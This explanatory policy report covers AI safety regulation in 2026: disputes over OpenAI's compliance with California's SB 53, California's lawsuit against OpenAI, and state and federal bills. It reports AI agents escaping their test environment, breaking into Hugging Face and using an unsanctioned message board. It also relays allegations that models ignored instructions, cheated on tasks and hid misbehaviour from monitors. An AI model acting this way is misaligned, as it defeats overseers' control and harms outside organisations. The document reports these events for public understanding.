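Within six weeks of California's new AI safety law taking effect, the Midas Project, the watchdog that graded companies' Seoul frameworks, accused OpenAI of breaking it. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it rated "High" for cybersecurity risk. The group claimed that the company had left out safeguards that OpenAI's framework required for such a model (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). Those safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities.

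OpenAI replied that the framework requires them only when a model combines high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. Its tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy. The Midas Project read the framework as requiring them for high cyber risk alone. OpenAI said it was "confident in our compliance", but admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report published with the model.

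OpenAI's defence depends on indirect tests, because the company has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin of Encode said the framework didn't look ambiguous to him. Encode has a stake in how the law works, because it was one of three groups that sponsored SB 53, according to a bill analysis by the California Legislature (2025).

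SB 53 has no rule for interpreting an unclear framework. It excuses a misleading statement that was reasonable and made in good faith, but it has no such exception for failing to follow the framework. Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it. Companies would have a reason to write clearly if courts treated frameworks the same way, but vague wording would protect them if courts accepted any plausible reading.

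The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no finding or penalty was publicly known by 4 December. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the potential violation "especially embarrassing" because the law requires so little. A company can choose its own plan and change it as needed, but it must follow the plan and not lie about it.

Unlike in the Gemini dispute, an authority can now decide whether the company kept its word. But a watchdog can't make the attorney general bring a case, and if he decides not to, the public may never learn why.

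### The same companies before and after the law

All five leading American developers had published a framework by December 2025, before SB 53 required one. According to the law's text, major developers had already made this a voluntary practice, but not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail.

| Company | Before 2026 | Under the law | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Promised to pause if it couldn't provide adequate safeguards | Promises to delay mainly depend on rivals, but it promises risk reports every three to six months | More specific about reporting, weaker on halting |
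| OpenAI | Had a framework with extra safeguards for "High" cyber risk | Says those safeguards also depend on long-range autonomy, and has a separate document on legal compliance | More specific about legal duties, narrower on the disputed safeguards |
| Google DeepMind | Had a framework, but published the Gemini 2.5 Pro card about a month late | Was still putting its framework into practice in mid-2026, and it was unclear who could stop a release | A firm legal deadline for reports, but no sign of a stricter framework |
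| Meta | Had a framework with conditions for halting | Said that it had largely put its framework into practice | More progress by its own account |
| xAI | Had a framework with procedures it "may utilize" and no conditions for halting development | Reviewers found no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a release decision | No clear improvement |

Companies became more specific about the reporting and compliance that SB 53 requires, while Anthropic weakened its conditions for halting, which the law lets each company set for itself. This fits the idea that SB 53 affected only the practices it covers. But Anthropic gave several other reasons for rewriting its policy, and the EU's rules were also pushing companies to report more.

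The evidence also covers a short period. The Future of Life Institute, whose index supplies much of the information for 2026, stopped collecting evidence in early June, five months after the law took effect. A company that changed its procedures because of the law might not have had a new version to show by then.

There is no good control group either. SB 53 was written for all five companies and took effect for them on the same day. Mistral and Z.ai, which still had no published framework in July, might serve as a comparison if the law doesn't cover them, but they differ from the American companies in size and nationality. Since SB 53 copied much of what companies were already doing, even full compliance would not show that the law had caused it.

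Researchers could learn more by comparing the practices the law requires of each company with those it leaves voluntary. Suppose all five companies began publishing their model reports on time, as required, but did the same amount of voluntary outside testing as before. A general increase in caution wouldn't easily explain that difference.

From 1 January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must report each year on the incidents it has reviewed, and the attorney general must report on whistleblower complaints. Both reports will contain only anonymised totals. The underlying incident reports are exempt from the state's public-records law, so outsiders may learn how many incidents companies reported but not which companies reported them.

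### A gap that the agent incidents exposed

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while SB 53 was in force, but the law may not have required a report. Three of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke that behaviour. The agents escaped their environment and used an unsanctioned message board, but it is debatable whether this meets every part of the definition.

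In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to close part of this gap (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). The company wants the law to require developers to monitor new models for incidents such as break-ins during training and testing. It also wants stronger security requirements throughout development. A year earlier, OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed.

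By then, OpenAI had spent heavily on these measures, at what it called "great cost and delays to frontier research". Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, warned that imposing similar costs on newer developers could create a "moat" around established ones, but said the protections might also be necessary. California could limit this effect by keeping its exemption for smaller companies.

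### When a broken promise counts as deception

Consumer-protection law offers another way to enforce a promise. American states generally forbid businesses to deceive the public, including about promises they made voluntarily. In 1998, the Federal Trade Commission used the federal version of this rule against the website host GeoCities, accusing it of misrepresenting how it used members' personal information.

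A state could bring a similar case against an AI company that knowingly misleads customers by saying that outside experts test every model before release. A vague assurance that the company cares about safety is harder to disprove. A broken promise can also be a difficult case, because a company that meant to keep it and later changed its mind may not have lied.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, accusing it of having "misled and endangered the public", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The complaint calls OpenAI's safety promises deceptive, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). It alleges that the company was developing models that ignored instructions, cheated on tasks and tried to hide their misbehaviour from monitors.

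California makes two claims against OpenAI, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). The first relies on the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The second treats OpenAI's testing as a public nuisance, an activity that harms a whole community. The complaint says OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. That figure is not a count of confirmed attacks on other organisations.

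OpenAI said the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI developer has identified. It pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published and to its stronger safeguards. No court had ruled on the claims by the time of these reports.

California is seeking $2,500 per violation, so 400 violations would equal the maximum penalty for a single violation of SB 53. But the state also wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from them, and SB 53's penalty clause provides for neither. A court order could require monitoring systems and secure test environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). An older, general law might therefore change OpenAI's conduct more than SB 53, which California wrote for frontier developers.

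The state can also demand information. In the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026), Attorney General Rob Bonta described the subpoena as part of a broader inquiry into incidents involving the company's models. When he sued in November, his office said that OpenAI still hadn't answered "detailed questions" about the incidents. OpenAI disputes this, saying in part that it has engaged constructively. If a company won't answer a subpoena, the state can ask a court to enforce it, a power that the sponsors of the Seoul commitments didn't have over signatories.

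Private groups can try the same route. In November, four non-profits, including the Irreplaceable Education Fund, which is behind the campaign group Irreplaceable, prepared a *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. They want court orders. They can't seek penalties under SB 53 because only the attorney general can enforce its penalty clause.

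Other states have mostly sued OpenAI over the effects of ChatGPT on its users. The Florida Department of Legal Affairs, for instance, accuses the company of deceptive and unfair trade practices and wants to hold its chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable. These cases could establish that misleading safety claims are illegal. They wouldn't necessarily show that a company deceives consumers when it breaks a promise to governments at a summit, because few consumers have read those promises.

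A company can reduce its exposure to such suits by promising less in public. SB 53 partly prevents this by requiring large developers to keep publishing their frameworks.

### New York, Illinois and two more laws in California

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, her office said developers would have to report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with California's usual 15 days. The law also creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator, whose staff could have the time and expertise to read what companies file.

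OpenAI and Anthropic expressed support for the law at the time while calling for federal rules. But OpenAI's president is one of the main donors to the political network that later spent heavily to defeat Alex Bores, who had written the bill.

Illinois's SB 315 will require covered developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028. California's SB 53 doesn't require them, and under the White House Accord a company can hire an auditor in December 2026 and dismiss it a year later. Until 2028, the signatories' audits can give researchers a useful baseline for what audits achieve without a legal duty.

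An audit requirement creates demand for auditors, including lenient ones. California's SB 813 and AB 1405, both from September 2026, grew out of proposals to deal with this. AB 1405 began as a plan to register AI auditors with the state and let the public report misconduct. An early version of SB 813 would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI systems, with some protection in lawsuits for developers that obtained a certificate. This protection could draw companies into a voluntary scheme even if they cared little about publicity, but it would also reduce the pressure on them if the certifiers were careless.

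California may go further. Newsom has also ordered research into a "kill switch" for AI agents that escape control, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) think the states may move faster than Congress. Their *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* reports that Democrats won control of six more state governments in November and will hold 30 governorships.

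### The fight in Congress over state rules

The main House bill is the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced in June 2026. It would require incident reports, independent audits and continuing safety assessments, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). It would also let the commerce secretary suspend a model's development, release or internal use by emergency order if the model presented "an imminent catastrophic risk", a power that no California official has under SB 53.

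In November, Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, was reworking the bill so that it would override only state laws less strict than the federal one. A federal law of this kind is a *floor*, which states can exceed, while a *ceiling* stops them from going further. If Congress required an audit every two years, Illinois could keep its annual audits under a floor but not under a ceiling.

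A federal ceiling would give developers one set of rules instead of several. OpenAI and Anthropic had both proposed one in June, though Anthropic supported it only if the federal law was rigorous. Trahan's version would give companies new federal duties without removing the stricter state ones, so they would have less reason to support it. Obernolte hadn't agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him. Her draft would also require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement.

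Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a separate bill in September. It would give developers a *duty of care*, requiring them to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The government could block the release of some unsafe models, and companies could challenge those decisions in federal court. In return, the bill would override state AI laws. The negotiators had not published a text and disagreed about who should run the safety tests.

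The talks had stalled by the end of that month, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Cruz said that the parties had no agreement and that the committee couldn't consider a bill before the election. Opponents also blocked a separate bill on government access to models before release.

The election made a federal law more likely but didn't guarantee one. From January, Democrats will hold at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. Even if they all vote together, a bill will need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that end a filibuster, a delaying tactic that can stop most bills. Overriding a veto by President Trump would take two thirds of each chamber, so Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to join them.

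Some Republicans are interested. The FRONTIER Act had 11 co-sponsors from both parties by mid-November, and a new cross-party group on AI safety had more than two dozen House members. But that is well short of a veto-proof majority, so for now supporters probably need to either get Trump's consent or attach a bill to legislation he wants to sign.

Trump may want limits on state regulation in return for supporting a federal law. He signed an executive order in 2025 aimed at blocking state AI safety laws, and California has opposed three federal attempts to prevent state regulation. California's SB 53, by its own terms, doesn't apply where federal law overrides it. A federal law that imposed weak duties and barred states from adding stricter ones could leave the companies with fewer obligations than they have now.
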